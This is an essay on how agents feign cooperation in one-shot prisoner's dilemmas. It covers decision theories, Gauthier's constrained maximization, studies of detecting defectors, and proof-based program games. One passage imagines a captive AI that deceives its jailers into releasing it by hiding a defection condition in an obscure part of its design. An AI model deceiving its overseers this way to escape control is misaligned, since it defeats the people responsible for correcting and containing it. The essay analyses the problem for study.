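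An EDT agent adds the effects of direct correlation and reciprocity. If direct correlation raises the chance that Ada cooperates when Ben does by 0.2, and reciprocity raises it by another 0.4, the total is 0.6 and Ben should cooperate. One commenter doubted that the two are clearly distinct. People may be kind because their ancestors kept meeting others who were kind for similar reasons, and that kindness is already a sort of prediction.

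The distinction between direct correlation and reciprocity is still useful here, because a feigner exploits them differently. Ben has to seem to think like Ada to exploit a belief in direct correlation, but he only has to seem likely to cooperate to exploit reciprocity. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows how programs that can read each other can prevent the second kind of exploitation by using proofs about what the opponent will do.

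Without such proofs, predictions are rough. The analysis models this with a set S of all the players who look the same to Ada. Many possible people fit the few facts she knows about Ben, and only some of them would cooperate. If her beliefs about S are accurate on average, one more cooperator in S makes her slightly more willing to trust every member. A feigner then benefits from Ada's trust in the members of S, and his own choice is evidence about how much she trusts them.

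Suppose that S has 1,000 members, and that Ben and 49 others will all make the same decision. Everyone they meet can judge only S as a whole, and cooperates with a probability equal to the share of cooperators in S. If Ben feigns, so do the other 49, and the probability falls by 5 percentage points. Each of the 1,000 members then loses 0.1 points on average, while each of the 50 who feign gains 1 point by defecting.

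| Whose points Ben cares about | Gain from defecting | Loss of trust | Net effect of feigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own | 1 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| All 1,000 members' equally | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Only those of the 50 who decide as he does | 50 | 5 | +45 |

If Ben cares only about himself, the evidence from his own choice will not deter him from feigning unless more than half of S would decide as he does. If he cares equally about every member, feigning is a bad idea however few would decide as he does. Defecting benefits only those who decide as he does, while the loss of trust harms everyone in S, so the outcome depends on whether those people are also the ones he cares about.

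DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, gives a reason to expect the last row of the table. The essay is about cooperating with distant agents who decide in similar ways but may want different things. It sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, a deceiver can expect his choice to correlate mainly with the choices of others who want what he wants, and these others share in the gains.

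The author acknowledges weak points in the analysis. The direct correlation between two strangers may be extremely small, particularly once they have seen how other people play. Civilisations like ours may also be too poor at prediction for reciprocity alone to have much effect. The author thinks the riskiest step is the assumption that Ada's beliefs about S are right on average. If feigners have misled her about S as a whole, that assumption is false, and her trust won't necessarily fall when more of them defect.

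### Feigning the link instead of the creed

The reply does defeat the crudest feigner, since Ben gains nothing by calling his decision theory FDT if Ada ignores the label. But she cannot observe the link directly, just as she could not observe b. She has to estimate it from how he argues, how he has behaved in similar cases or how he came to his views. Each of these is again a similarity cue, which a feigner can imitate if he knows she looks for it.

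The defender of FDT who described the jailers makes the same point about their captive. An AI that would keep the bargain has a strong incentive to let people see that it would, but an AI that means to cheat has an even stronger incentive to make them think they have seen this. If people can't follow everything that goes on inside the AI, it can offer no argument that a cheat couldn't also offer.

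Understanding most of how the AI decides would not be enough either, because the jailers could still be wrong about what it will do to them. Suppose it cooperates only with agents that can find a password hidden in some obscure part of its mind. An agent better at reading the AI's mind finds the password, and the two cooperate. The jailers recognise most of the design, mistake the obscure part for a harmless complication and release the AI. It then defects against them because, although it is a conditional cooperator, they don't meet its condition.

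Better evidence still helps Ada if it is harder to fake. Imitating her reasoning convincingly over many problems takes much more work than learning a slogan. The reply therefore weakens the claim that feigning is easy, but it doesn't show that feigning is impossible or that every victim has made a mistake in decision theory.

The argument from the deceiver's own evidence can't fill this gap, because it would persuade only some deceivers. A feigner who follows CDT decides by what his defection will cause, and it doesn't cause others like him to defect or Ada to have expected it. He can grant that his choice is bad news about others like him and defect anyway. The exception is when Ada predicts Ben by running a detailed simulation of him, because he then can't be sure that he isn't the simulated Ben, whose choice does affect hers.

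As the table shows, the argument may also fail to persuade a feigner who follows EDT if he cares only about his own score and few others would follow him. It works best on EDT agents who care about all the agents that others might mistake for them, but those EDT agents were never the most likely to feign.

### Agents that are nearly copies

All of this assumes there is a fact about how strongly two agents are linked. That fact is clear enough for exact copies, but there is no agreed way to work it out for agents that differ slightly.

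In another Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one participant wanted a measure of similarity between agents that required more than matching choices. The measure also had to change smoothly, so that agents whose algorithms differed only in some extremely improbable case would cooperate almost as readily as exact copies. Another participant pointed out that programs written in quite different ways can already cooperate if each can show that the other will, but this did not answer the question of how alike two non-identical algorithms are.

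Treutlein suggested imagining an oracle that knows, for any two fully described algorithms in fully described situations, which combinations of choices are possible. Ada doesn't know exactly which algorithm Ben is running, what situation he thinks he is in or what the oracle would answer, so her estimate of the link can rise and fall smoothly as she learns more. But Treutlein thought that for any two fully described cases, the algorithms are either logically identical or not. He admitted that he didn't know how the oracle would work in general, and said that humans might even turn out never to correlate with anything.

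FDT may give its sincere followers an answer to this reply. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that an FDT agent considering a choice supposes that FDT recommends it, and so that every FDT agent in history would choose the same way in that problem. If Ben really follows FDT and is considering whether to feign, he has to suppose that FDT recommends feigning to everyone in his position. Really sharing a decision theory could therefore link two agents' choices, although merely professing it could not.

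But to apply this supposition, we would have to work out what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not specify how to do that. It is also unclear when two agents count as being in the same position. Ada is deciding how to answer a stranger who sounds sincere, while Ben may be deciding how to treat someone he already expects to cooperate. If that means they face different problems, FDT could recommend that she cooperate and that he defect.

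The program Steve proposed shows why we can't wait for an exact theory before asking how alike two agents are in a particular decision. It is a copy of Isaac's agent with one added instruction, to defect against the original. Its code and its behaviour across all situations are almost identical to the original's, but when the two play each other, the original's choice has no influence on the copy's move. Ada needs to know how alike she and Ben are in this decision, and relying on a measure of their general likeness could lead her to cooperate with a feigner.

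She could refuse to cooperate unless she is nearly certain of a link. That would protect her from most feigners, but if Treutlein's pessimistic suggestion is right, it would also rule out almost every sincere partner. Oesterheld himself expects superrationality to have few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, because people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide.

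## The reply that feigners give themselves away

Some of that better evidence comes from faces, voices and habits. Ben may hesitate over a question that a sincere person would answer at once, or sound too keen when he promises to cooperate. If Ada can read such signs well enough, she will usually recognize a feigner and defect. Ben would then have done better if he had really been the kind of person he was pretending to be.

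This reply drops the assumption that nobody detects feigners. If Ben's disposition shows on his face, it affects how Ada treats him, and even a follower of CDT would take that effect into account. The reply therefore doesn't require Ada and Ben to think alike or to follow EDT or FDT.

### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) tries to derive morality from self-interest. He takes up a challenge from Thomas Hobbes, whose character the Foole grants that making an agreement can be rational but sees no reason to keep it when he would gain more by breaking it.

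Gauthier answers by comparing dispositions instead of single acts. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever he expects to benefit him most. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair joint plan, such as mutual cooperation, as long as she expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. Among people who won't do their part, she acts like a straightforward maximizer.

Suppose Ada thinks Ben is 60% likely to cooperate, whatever she does. She can expect 1.2 points from cooperating and 2.2 from defecting, so a straightforward maximizer would defect. A constrained maximizer would cooperate, because 1.2 is more than the 1 point she would get if both defected.

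Gauthier first assumes that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Everyone defects against a straightforward maximizer, so he gets 1. A constrained maximizer gets 2 from each of her own kind and 1 from everyone else. If a share r of the others are constrained maximizers, she averages 1 + r, which is more than 1 if there are any others like her. Someone who could choose a disposition would therefore choose constraint.

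Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that this argument assumes that people have only two dispositions to choose from and that everyone can see which one a person has. A feigner is a straightforward maximizer who looks like a constrained one, so these assumptions rule him out.

Even then, two constrained maximizers might fail to cooperate. Ada can see that Ben will cooperate if he expects her to, and he can see the same about her. Neither knows yet what the other will do, so each may wait for the other. Ada could instead resolve to cooperate with all constrained maximizers, but if that resolution is also what makes someone a constrained maximizer, the definition is circular.

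Mintoff discusses a repair by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, who ties the disposition to some independent property. One candidate is being ready to return cooperation when moving second in a turn-taking version of the game. Ada could then look for that property, but a feigner could imitate it. If Ben has returned cooperation in the past, he may have done so because people were watching.

### How well cooperators must read each other

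Gauthier regarded full transparency as unrealistic and assumed translucency instead. Others can judge a translucent person's disposition better than by guessing, though not with certainty. Whether constraint is still advantageous depends on how often people judge correctly.

Let r again be the share of constrained maximizers, and suppose that everyone else is a feigner. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a feigner, the feigner exploits her with probability q, and otherwise both defect.

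Compared with the 1 point from mutual defection, a constrained maximizer gains a point when she cooperates with another of her kind, which happens in a share rp of her meetings. She loses a point when a feigner exploits her, which happens in a share (1 − r)q. A feigner gains two points whenever he exploits someone, in a share rq of his meetings. So

- a constrained maximizer earns 1 + rp − (1 − r)q,
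- a feigner earns 1 + 2rq.

The first is larger when rp exceeds (1 + r)q, or

- p/q > (1 + r)/r.

Gauthier's own formula uses a scale on which the exploited player gets 0, the exploiter gets 1, and each player gets u from mutual defection or v from mutual cooperation. His condition is that p/q exceeds (1 − u)/(v − u) + (1 − r)u/(r(v − u)). Dividing Ada's points by three puts u at 1/3 and v at 2/3. The threshold for p/q is then 2 + (1 − r)/r, which equals (1 + r)/r.

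The table shows what this requires. The last column assumes that constrained maximizers recognise each other 90% of the time.

| Share r of constrained maximizers | p/q must exceed | Share of feigners they must catch if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 92% |

A constrained maximizer must be at least twice as likely to cooperate with another sincere player as with a feigner, even when nearly everyone is sincere. When sincere players are rare, she must be almost impossible to fool.

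Cooperation is better than general defection under a lower standard: p/q only has to exceed (1 − r)/r, which is about 0.43 when r is 0.7. With that r, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, constrained maximizers earn 1.48 and have good reason to go on cooperating, but feigners earn 1.70. Gauthier needs the higher standard because he wants to show that a self-interested person would choose constraint over pretence.

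The derivation leaves out the case where Ada trusts a sincere partner who mistakes her for a feigner and defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) revises the argument to allow for accidental exploitation. This changes little in Ada's game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2. If sincere players trust one another with probability h, they average 1 + h when they meet. The condition above still holds, with h in place of p.

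Franssen has a more serious objection, which Mintoff shares. Gauthier's chooser picks her disposition as if everyone else's were already fixed, although the others are supposed to be rational and face the same choice. According to Franssen, the argument may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, constraint does better than feigning when r is above 1/2 and worse when it is below. People choosing their dispositions at the same time could settle on either, and their ability to read one another doesn't determine which.

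The argument also assumes that Ada can treat each partner differently. Athletes who have agreed not to take drugs can't do this. Even if one of them correctly detects that a rival is cheating, she can't take drugs against that rival alone and go on cooperating with the rest.

### Why pretending might be hard

Gauthier's argument needs a reason to think that p is high and q is low. The economist Robert Frank offered one in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Feelings such as guilt and sympathy lead people to keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. These feelings also have outward signs, including blushes, changes of voice and facial movements that few people can produce at will. A mimic has to fake the signs that a sincere person shows without trying.

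Frank expected honest people and mimics to coexist. Mimics would take over if nobody could tell them from honest people, and they would die out if everyone could do so without effort. But checking takes effort. Suppose Ada can identify any feigner for certain by giving up 0.2 points. She then averages 0.8 + r if she checks everyone and 2r if she trusts everyone, so checking is better only while r is below 0.8. Once feigners make up less than a fifth of the population, sincere people stop checking and feigning becomes worthwhile again.

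The economist David Friedman gave a different reason, in a passage that Buterin (2015) quotes at length in *Superrationality and DAOs*. Friedman observes that what goes on in people's heads shows to some extent on the outside, and that people have limited time and brainpower for each decision. An honest man who wants to seem honest can say and do what comes naturally. But a man who is honest only when it suits him has to decide what to do, for instance by judging whether he could steal something unnoticed, and also work out how he would look and feel if he were the person he is pretending to be.

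Most people feign honesty badly, so Friedman concludes that a selfish person might earn more by really becoming honest. He thinks people can do this through training, as habits of telling the truth and not stealing turn into tastes and doing wrong comes to feel uncomfortable even when nobody is looking.

The double calculation is a heavy burden for someone who must keep up a pretence among friends for years, but it hardly burdens Ben, who only has to say one sentence before a single round. He already knows that he will defect, so he may even have less to think about than a sincere player, who has to work out whether the two choices are linked.

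Friedman and Frank also describe signs of honesty and kindness, which are not signs of a decision theory. An agent that cooperates because FDT recommends it may feel and show no warmth towards its partner. Ada could mistake such an agent for a feigner, or trust a kind person whose choice is unconnected to hers. Friedman's and Frank's arguments help her most if Ben's intention to defect makes him uneasy, whatever theory he holds.

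Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, applies Friedman's argument to superrationality. He calls people "leaky agents" because everything they do reveals a little of what he calls their source code. If two players can each tell to some degree whether the other is virtuous, Buterin's strategy is to cooperate with a partner who seems virtuous and defect against anyone else. He defines virtuous players as those who follow this strategy. He thinks human cultures already have a similar practice of distrusting people who make themselves hard to read, as in the saying that you should never trust someone who doesn't drink.

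He concludes that a virtuous agent always does at least as well as one that isn't. This is true if the players never misread each other, but he has assumed only some accuracy. If half the players are virtuous, p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, virtuous agents earn 1.25 and feigners earn 1.40.

Buterin calls his proposal a crazy idea and says he may not even think it more likely than not to be right. He also concedes two exceptions. Sociopaths can seem friendly while planning to defect at every moment, and he considers them perhaps the main flaw in the system among humans. People are also much less leaky online, which he thinks partly explains why scams are more common there. This second exception applies to strangers who profess a decision theory to each other on a forum.

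Large organisations can also avoid leaks by dividing work between departments. Buterin describes a company whose marketing department presents it as friendly while a separate department deals with customers. Staff in the second department may not know that whoever makes the product is less virtuous than they are. Nobody there has to do Friedman's double calculation, because the person who makes the promise believes it and someone else breaks it. Buterin proposes making organisations far leakier than people, even running them on fully public code.

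### Better deceivers and better detectors

Parfit (2001) remarks that it would be best to appear to have a useful disposition while actually remaining prudent. To test Gauthier's view, he nevertheless grants that people are too translucent to deceive one another. He then points out that a disposition to carry out threats could be in someone's interest, just as trustworthiness could. If it is rational to act on any disposition that was worth acquiring, such a person should carry out a failed threat even though doing so will only cause harm.

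That challenge matters for feigning because Ada reads Ben's disposition before he acts. Suppose Ben has made himself trustworthy, and Ada has seen this and decided to cooperate. He can still ask why he shouldn't defect, now that her decision no longer depends on him. Gauthier answers that if a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too. If Parfit is right to doubt this, Ada can read Ben correctly and still lose, even though he never pretended.

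Other critics deny that people are translucent enough for Gauthier's argument. Sayre-McCord (1989) raises the problem of deception in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*. If skilled deceivers can pass as constrained maximizers, the argument gives them no reason to actually become them. It recommends honesty only to poor liars, who might do better to learn to lie well.

Gauthier replies that constrained maximizers should train too. Those who neglect to develop their ability to judge others won't gain from constraint, so a rational cooperator will practise judging them. As she improves, she finds more sincere partners and loses less to feigners.

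But both sides can practise, and the feigner often has more to gain. If training raises p by 0.1 and lowers q by 0.1, a constrained maximizer gains 0.1 points per meeting, whatever r is. If better acting raises q by 0.1, a feigner gains 0.2r points, which is 0.18 when 90% of people are sincere. An equal improvement is therefore worth more to the feigner whenever more than half the population is sincere. Sincere people can, though, warn one another about a feigner whom only one of them has caught.

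Detection can also deter feigners without turning them into sincere cooperators. *The problem of opportunity* (Goodman, 2023) simulates populations of agents that meet in random pairs. The cooperators defect against defectors and punish them at a loss to themselves. In one model, some agents are mimics, and each agent has one score for skill at mimicry and another for sensitivity to mimicry in others. A mimic tricks a cooperator and defects if the mimic's skill is more than twice the cooperator's sensitivity. Otherwise, the mimic cooperates for that meeting and then returns to its usual strategy.

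Cooperation survives in this model without sincere cooperators replacing everyone else. Mimics also cooperate when they face an alert partner, and the simulation counts those acts as cooperation. Goodman then adds covert mimics, some of whom can defect undetected. He concludes that a population may keep cooperating only because its free riders lack an opportunity to defect.

Goodman cites an experiment by Dana and colleagues as an example of what people do when they get the opportunity. One player received a sum of money and could share it with another. The player could instead leave quietly with 90% of the sum, and the other would never learn that there had been anything to share. Just under half of the players took this option. Many of them might have shared if they could not have left unnoticed.

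Ada should therefore be careful about trusting Ben on his record. If he has always cooperated with people who could see through him, he may be sincere, or a mimic who never had a chance to exploit anyone. A sincere cooperator and a mimic will behave differently when they deal with someone less perceptive, or when they move from conversation to text messages.

### Can people predict a partner's choice?

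Frank tested his theory with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, then each played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They chose in private and predicted what each partner would do.

Players cooperated about 74% of the time. Partners predicted to cooperate did so 81% of the time, and partners predicted to defect did so 57% of the time. Random guesses would have been right 74% of the time for cooperation and 26% for defection, so the players had learned something about each other.

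These figures imply that the players identified about 40% of the defectors and wrongly suspected about 11% of the cooperators. If people acted on guesses this good in Ada and Ben's game, sincere cooperators would trust each other with probability 0.89 and trust feigners with probability 0.60. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.5, but Gauthier's condition requires about 2.4 when 74% of players are sincere. The cooperators would average 1.50 points and the feigners 1.88. The experiment supports the claim that people are translucent, but they don't seem translucent enough to make feigning unprofitable.

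It is also unclear how many of the defectors were feigning, because some may have hinted that they would defect and others may have changed their minds after the conversation. Correct predictions don't always show skill at reading people, either. If a group gets on well, its members may become both more willing to cooperate and more likely to expect cooperation, and many of their predictions will then be correct.

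Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay ran three more studies of this type for *We Can See Inside* (2016) and analysed them together with the other replications they knew of. They confirmed that people can predict a partner's choice better than chance after a short meeting, even though everyone knows the game is coming and has a reason to deceive. The original result is therefore unlikely to have been a fluke.

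Verplaetse, Vanneste and Braeckman (2007), in *You Can Judge a Book by Its Cover*, showed people photographs of players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The viewers could tell cooperators from defectors at better than chance from photographs taken at the moment of decision in the real game, but not from photographs with a neutral expression. This is a problem for Gauthier, who needs people to recognise a lasting disposition before the game. If a defector's face changes only at the moment of choosing, Ada may notice too late.

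DeSteno and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting the Trustworthiness of Novel Partners in Economic Exchange*, tested something close to Buterin's point about the internet. Pairs of strangers got to know each other either face to face or by online chat, then played a game in which each could keep tokens or give them to the partner, to whom they were worth twice as much. The two groups were about equally generous, but those who had met in person predicted their partners' behaviour more accurately. The researchers linked selfish play with a combination of leaning away, crossing the arms, touching the face and touching the hands.

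In a second experiment, people talked to a robot controlled by the researchers and trusted it less when it made the same four movements. The robot had no selfish intentions, so the participants were responding to the movements themselves. A feigner who knew about these movements could try to avoid them.

Detection looks less reliable in studies of lying than in the games. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who had no special aids or training. On average they recognised 61% of true statements as true and 47% of lies as lies, or 54% correct overall. Someone who trusted people on this basis would trust 61% of honest speakers and 53% of liars. The ratio is 1.15, but Gauthier's condition requires a ratio above 2 even when nearly everyone is honest.

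Many of those liars had little at stake, and liars with more to lose may be easier to catch. The judges also seldom had half an hour to ask questions. Still, Ben's sentence about functional decision theory is more like those lies than like a long conversation, and hearing it would give Ada little evidence of whether he was lying.

### Trusting people who seem similar

Predicting that a stranger will cooperate is different from judging that he thinks the way you do. The psychologist Ilan Fischer has studied the second judgement. Under his rule, which Ada would also follow, a player cooperates if the matching probability m exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs.

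Fischer's *Friend or Foe* (2009) reports an experiment in which he led 215 undergraduates to feel either low or high similarity to an opponent, then had them play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He used two sets of payoffs with different thresholds. The table shows how many cooperated.

| Threshold | Low induced similarity | High induced similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

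People cooperated more when they felt similar to their opponent and when the payoffs required less similarity to justify cooperating. Both effects fit the rule, but it describes only a tendency, since many players who felt similar still defected and some who didn't feel similar cooperated.

*The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation* (2023) found that, under natural conditions, a short encounter with a stranger is enough for people to form an impression of similarity. That impression, together with the payoffs, accounted for their choices in the prisoner's dilemma and two other one-shot games.

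Neither result shows that people are good at judging similarity. In the experiment with undergraduates, Fischer could raise cooperation by changing how similar the opponent seemed, without making the opponent's choice depend any more on the player's, and a feigner would like to do the same.

People can also respond to similarities that have nothing to do with how anyone makes decisions. Burger and colleagues (2004), in *What a Coincidence!*, led some participants to believe that they shared a birthday with another person in the study, who was really working for the experimenters. This person then asked each participant, as a favour, to read an eight-page essay and write a page of comments by the next day. About 62% of those who thought they shared a birthday agreed, compared with 34% of the others.

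In another of their experiments, the supposed match was a type of fingerprint. About 82% of participants agreed to the request when told that the type was rare, 55% when told that it was common, and 48% when not told of any match. A fingerprint's rarity is no more evidence of how its owner reasons than the pink calculators' color was of their answers.

The assistant who pretended to share people's birthdays came closer to feigning than anyone in the prediction studies, and people did more for her because of it. But her request was not a prisoner's dilemma, and those who agreed to it did not expect her to do anything in return. They may simply have liked her better. People who would read an essay for a stranger with the same birthday might be more careful if money were at stake and they had a reason to ask what the stranger would do.

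## The reply that agents can read each other's code

A computer program can inspect another program's instructions before they play. Isaac relied on this when he answered that his agent would see the line Steve had added. Game theorists and logicians have worked out how to write agents that read each other's code in this way.

### Program games

In a program game, Ada and Ben each submit a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's code as input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, their programs form a program equilibrium, a term that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) explain in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this set-up is convenient because ordinary game theory can analyse Ada's and Ben's choices of what to submit, even though it is hard to say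 how a program should reason about another program that is reasoning about it.

Suppose Ben's program consists of an instruction to defect and a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer skips. The comment reads, "I follow functional decision theory, and I cooperate with others who do." A program that searches for such a sentence, as many did in the tournament Filan recalls, would cooperate with Ben's and get 0. A program that works out what Ben's instruction does can ignore the comment.

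The case for feigning depends on the assumption that once Ben has displayed the cue, his choice doesn't affect Ada's. But in a program game, Ben can defect only by submitting a program that defects, and Ada's program reads its code. His choice of program causally affects what hers does, so even a follower of CDT has a reason to submit a program that cooperates.

### CliqueBot

The simplest defence is a program now known as CliqueBot, which J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described in the 1980s. It compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. A program can access its own text through a standard technique called quining.

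If Ada and Ben both submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program defects and he gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots are in equilibrium. Steve's altered copy would fail the comparison because of its extra line.

A program with an extra space would also fail CliqueBot's test. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of mathematical logic, so the two would defect against each other even though they implement the same idea. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. Ada could give her program a list of acceptable texts, but she would have to anticipate the text of every sincere partner's program. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with code specific to its own causes. These systems would fail the test however willing they were to cooperate.

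### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Ada would do better with a program that responds to what Ben's program does, not how he wrote it. Her program could run Ben's and copy its move, but if his does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues analyse, instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. These axioms can describe programs because any program can be encoded as a number. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

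The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their instructions. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, using a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

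The two FairBots do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms can prove that if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. For the FairBots, the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, each will find it and cooperate. Anyone can establish this by reading their instructions.
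2. Let Q be the statement "If Q has a proof, both FairBots cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing statements that refer to themselves in this way.
3. Suppose Q has a proof. Since a proof can be checked mechanically, there is also a proof that Q has a proof. Combining the two gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
4. By step 1, they then do cooperate.
5. Steps 3 and 4 show that if Q has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. But that is exactly what Q states, so this reasoning is a proof of Q.
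6. Since Q has a proof, step 3 supplies a proof that both FairBots cooperate. They find it and do so.

The argument requires only that each FairBot would cooperate if it found a proof, not that it will cooperate. It fails at step 1 for a feigner, because a feigner's instructions don't make it cooperate when it finds a proof.

The result also depends on which kind of proof triggers an action. Critch and colleagues consider a seemingly kinder program that cooperates unless it can prove the other program will defect. When two of these programs meet, the same theorem implies that each can prove the other will defect, so both defect.

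Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate with each other even when they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBot belongs to a class of programs that respond only to how other programs behave. If two opponents provably act alike in every game, FairBot treats them alike, even if their code differs in comments, labels or style.

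FairBot's cooperation therefore doesn't depend on Ben sharing Ada's decision theory. It would cooperate with a program built on quite different principles and defect against one that resembled it in everything except how it played this game. Steve made the same distinction in his reply to Isaac.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which is like the rock with "cooperate" written on it. FairBot gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting, and Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. In that sense the virus is cooperating, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

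PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- the other program will cooperate with PrudentBot;
- the other program would defect against one that always defects.

A program that cooperates with everyone fails the check on how it treats a defector. Ada can't replace this check with a more careful look at how Ben's program would treat hers. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program of this class can both cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it considers only how the other program treats it.

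PrudentBot needs axioms slightly stronger than Peano Arithmetic to check how the other program treats a defector. To show that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot will find no proof that the defector cooperates. This is true if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, but a contradictory system would prove anything. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that consistency as an axiom for this check. It can then cooperate with FairBots and with copies of itself.

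### How the programs fare

The table shows the points Ada gets with each program. For comparison, it includes a program that cooperates whenever it finds the sentence from Ben's comment. The unconditional cooperator and defector don't contain that sentence, and the feigner consists of Ben's comment and his instruction to defect.

| Ada's program | Exact copy | Copy with one variable renamed | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Feigner |
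|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-searcher | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The feigner gets 3 from the sentence-searcher but only 1 from each of the other programs, which is no more than an open defector gets. Ben could have gotten 2 by submitting the same program as Ada.

This protection works only if Ada's program checks how Ben's program will treat it, rather than something that usually correlates with that. Barasz and colleagues illustrate the danger with JustBot, which cooperates with any program that cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot would treat most opponents the same way. But Ben could write a program that cooperates with FairBot and defects against everything else. JustBot would prove that Ben's program cooperates with FairBot, so it would cooperate and get 0.

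### The cost of proof

FairBot, as Barasz and colleagues define it, can search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch and colleagues study a version that searches only proofs up to a fixed number of characters. With a limit of ten characters, it couldn't prove even the simplest facts about another program. With a high enough limit, two such programs cooperate. But if they try every string of characters in order, the time they need to find a proof grows exponentially with its length.

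A bounded FairBot defects when it runs out of time, so a feigner gains nothing by making his code hard to analyse. This hurts sincere authors of tangled code, because FairBot can't tell their programs from defectors. Hard-to-analyse code does help a feigner against a program that cooperates unless it can prove defection, because that program will cooperate with a defector if the proof exceeds its limit.

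Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the trusting program also loses to a bounded FairBot, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and turns every proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects. FairBot gets 3 and the trusting program gets 0, although neither has hidden anything.

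PrudentBot is harder to adapt to limited computation, because it has to prove that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that such a proof can be longer than the limit on that search, and how much longer is an unsolved problem in logic. Critch and colleagues had left open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists.

Researchers disagree about how practical this is. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two bounded FairBots could find their proof and cooperate on an ordinary computer if they searched more cleverly, for instance by trying the known proof first. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls formal verification of a program written by an adversary "hopeless in practice". Both may be right, since two programmers who want their programs to pass can write them to suit the test. Ada, however, has to deal with strangers who have no such arrangement with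 her.

Duclaux and colleagues give some idea of the work involved. They studied a dozen short programs. Running the proof searches would have taken too long, so they proved how the searches would end. Their computer-checked proofs and definitions come to about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote.

Simulation takes less computation, and a small change keeps two programs from simulating each other forever. In a version by Oesterheld, the program cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move. When two of these meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. A defector gains little from the 1%, averaging 1.02 points while a sincere partner gets 2. Oesterheld (2022) also shows, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, that this program and a proof-based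 FairBot cooperate with each other, so sincere authors don't have to agree on a method.

The repair fails with three players because each program then has two others to simulate. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), every simulation therefore starts almost two new ones on average, and the number of simulations keeps growing.

### The code shown and the code that runs

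CliqueBot, FairBot and PrudentBot work as intended only if the code Ben shows is the code he runs and nothing outside it affects the move. Otherwise Ben could show FairBot's text and run a program that defects. He could also show a program that fetches its final instruction from his own computer, or choose the move himself at the last moment.

The displayed code would then be a similarity cue like any other. If everyone showed the text of FairBot but only some ran it, the impostors would have the same one-point lead as people who merely said they followed FDT. Proving that the displayed text cooperates doesn't help Ada, because the impostor's text would pass too.

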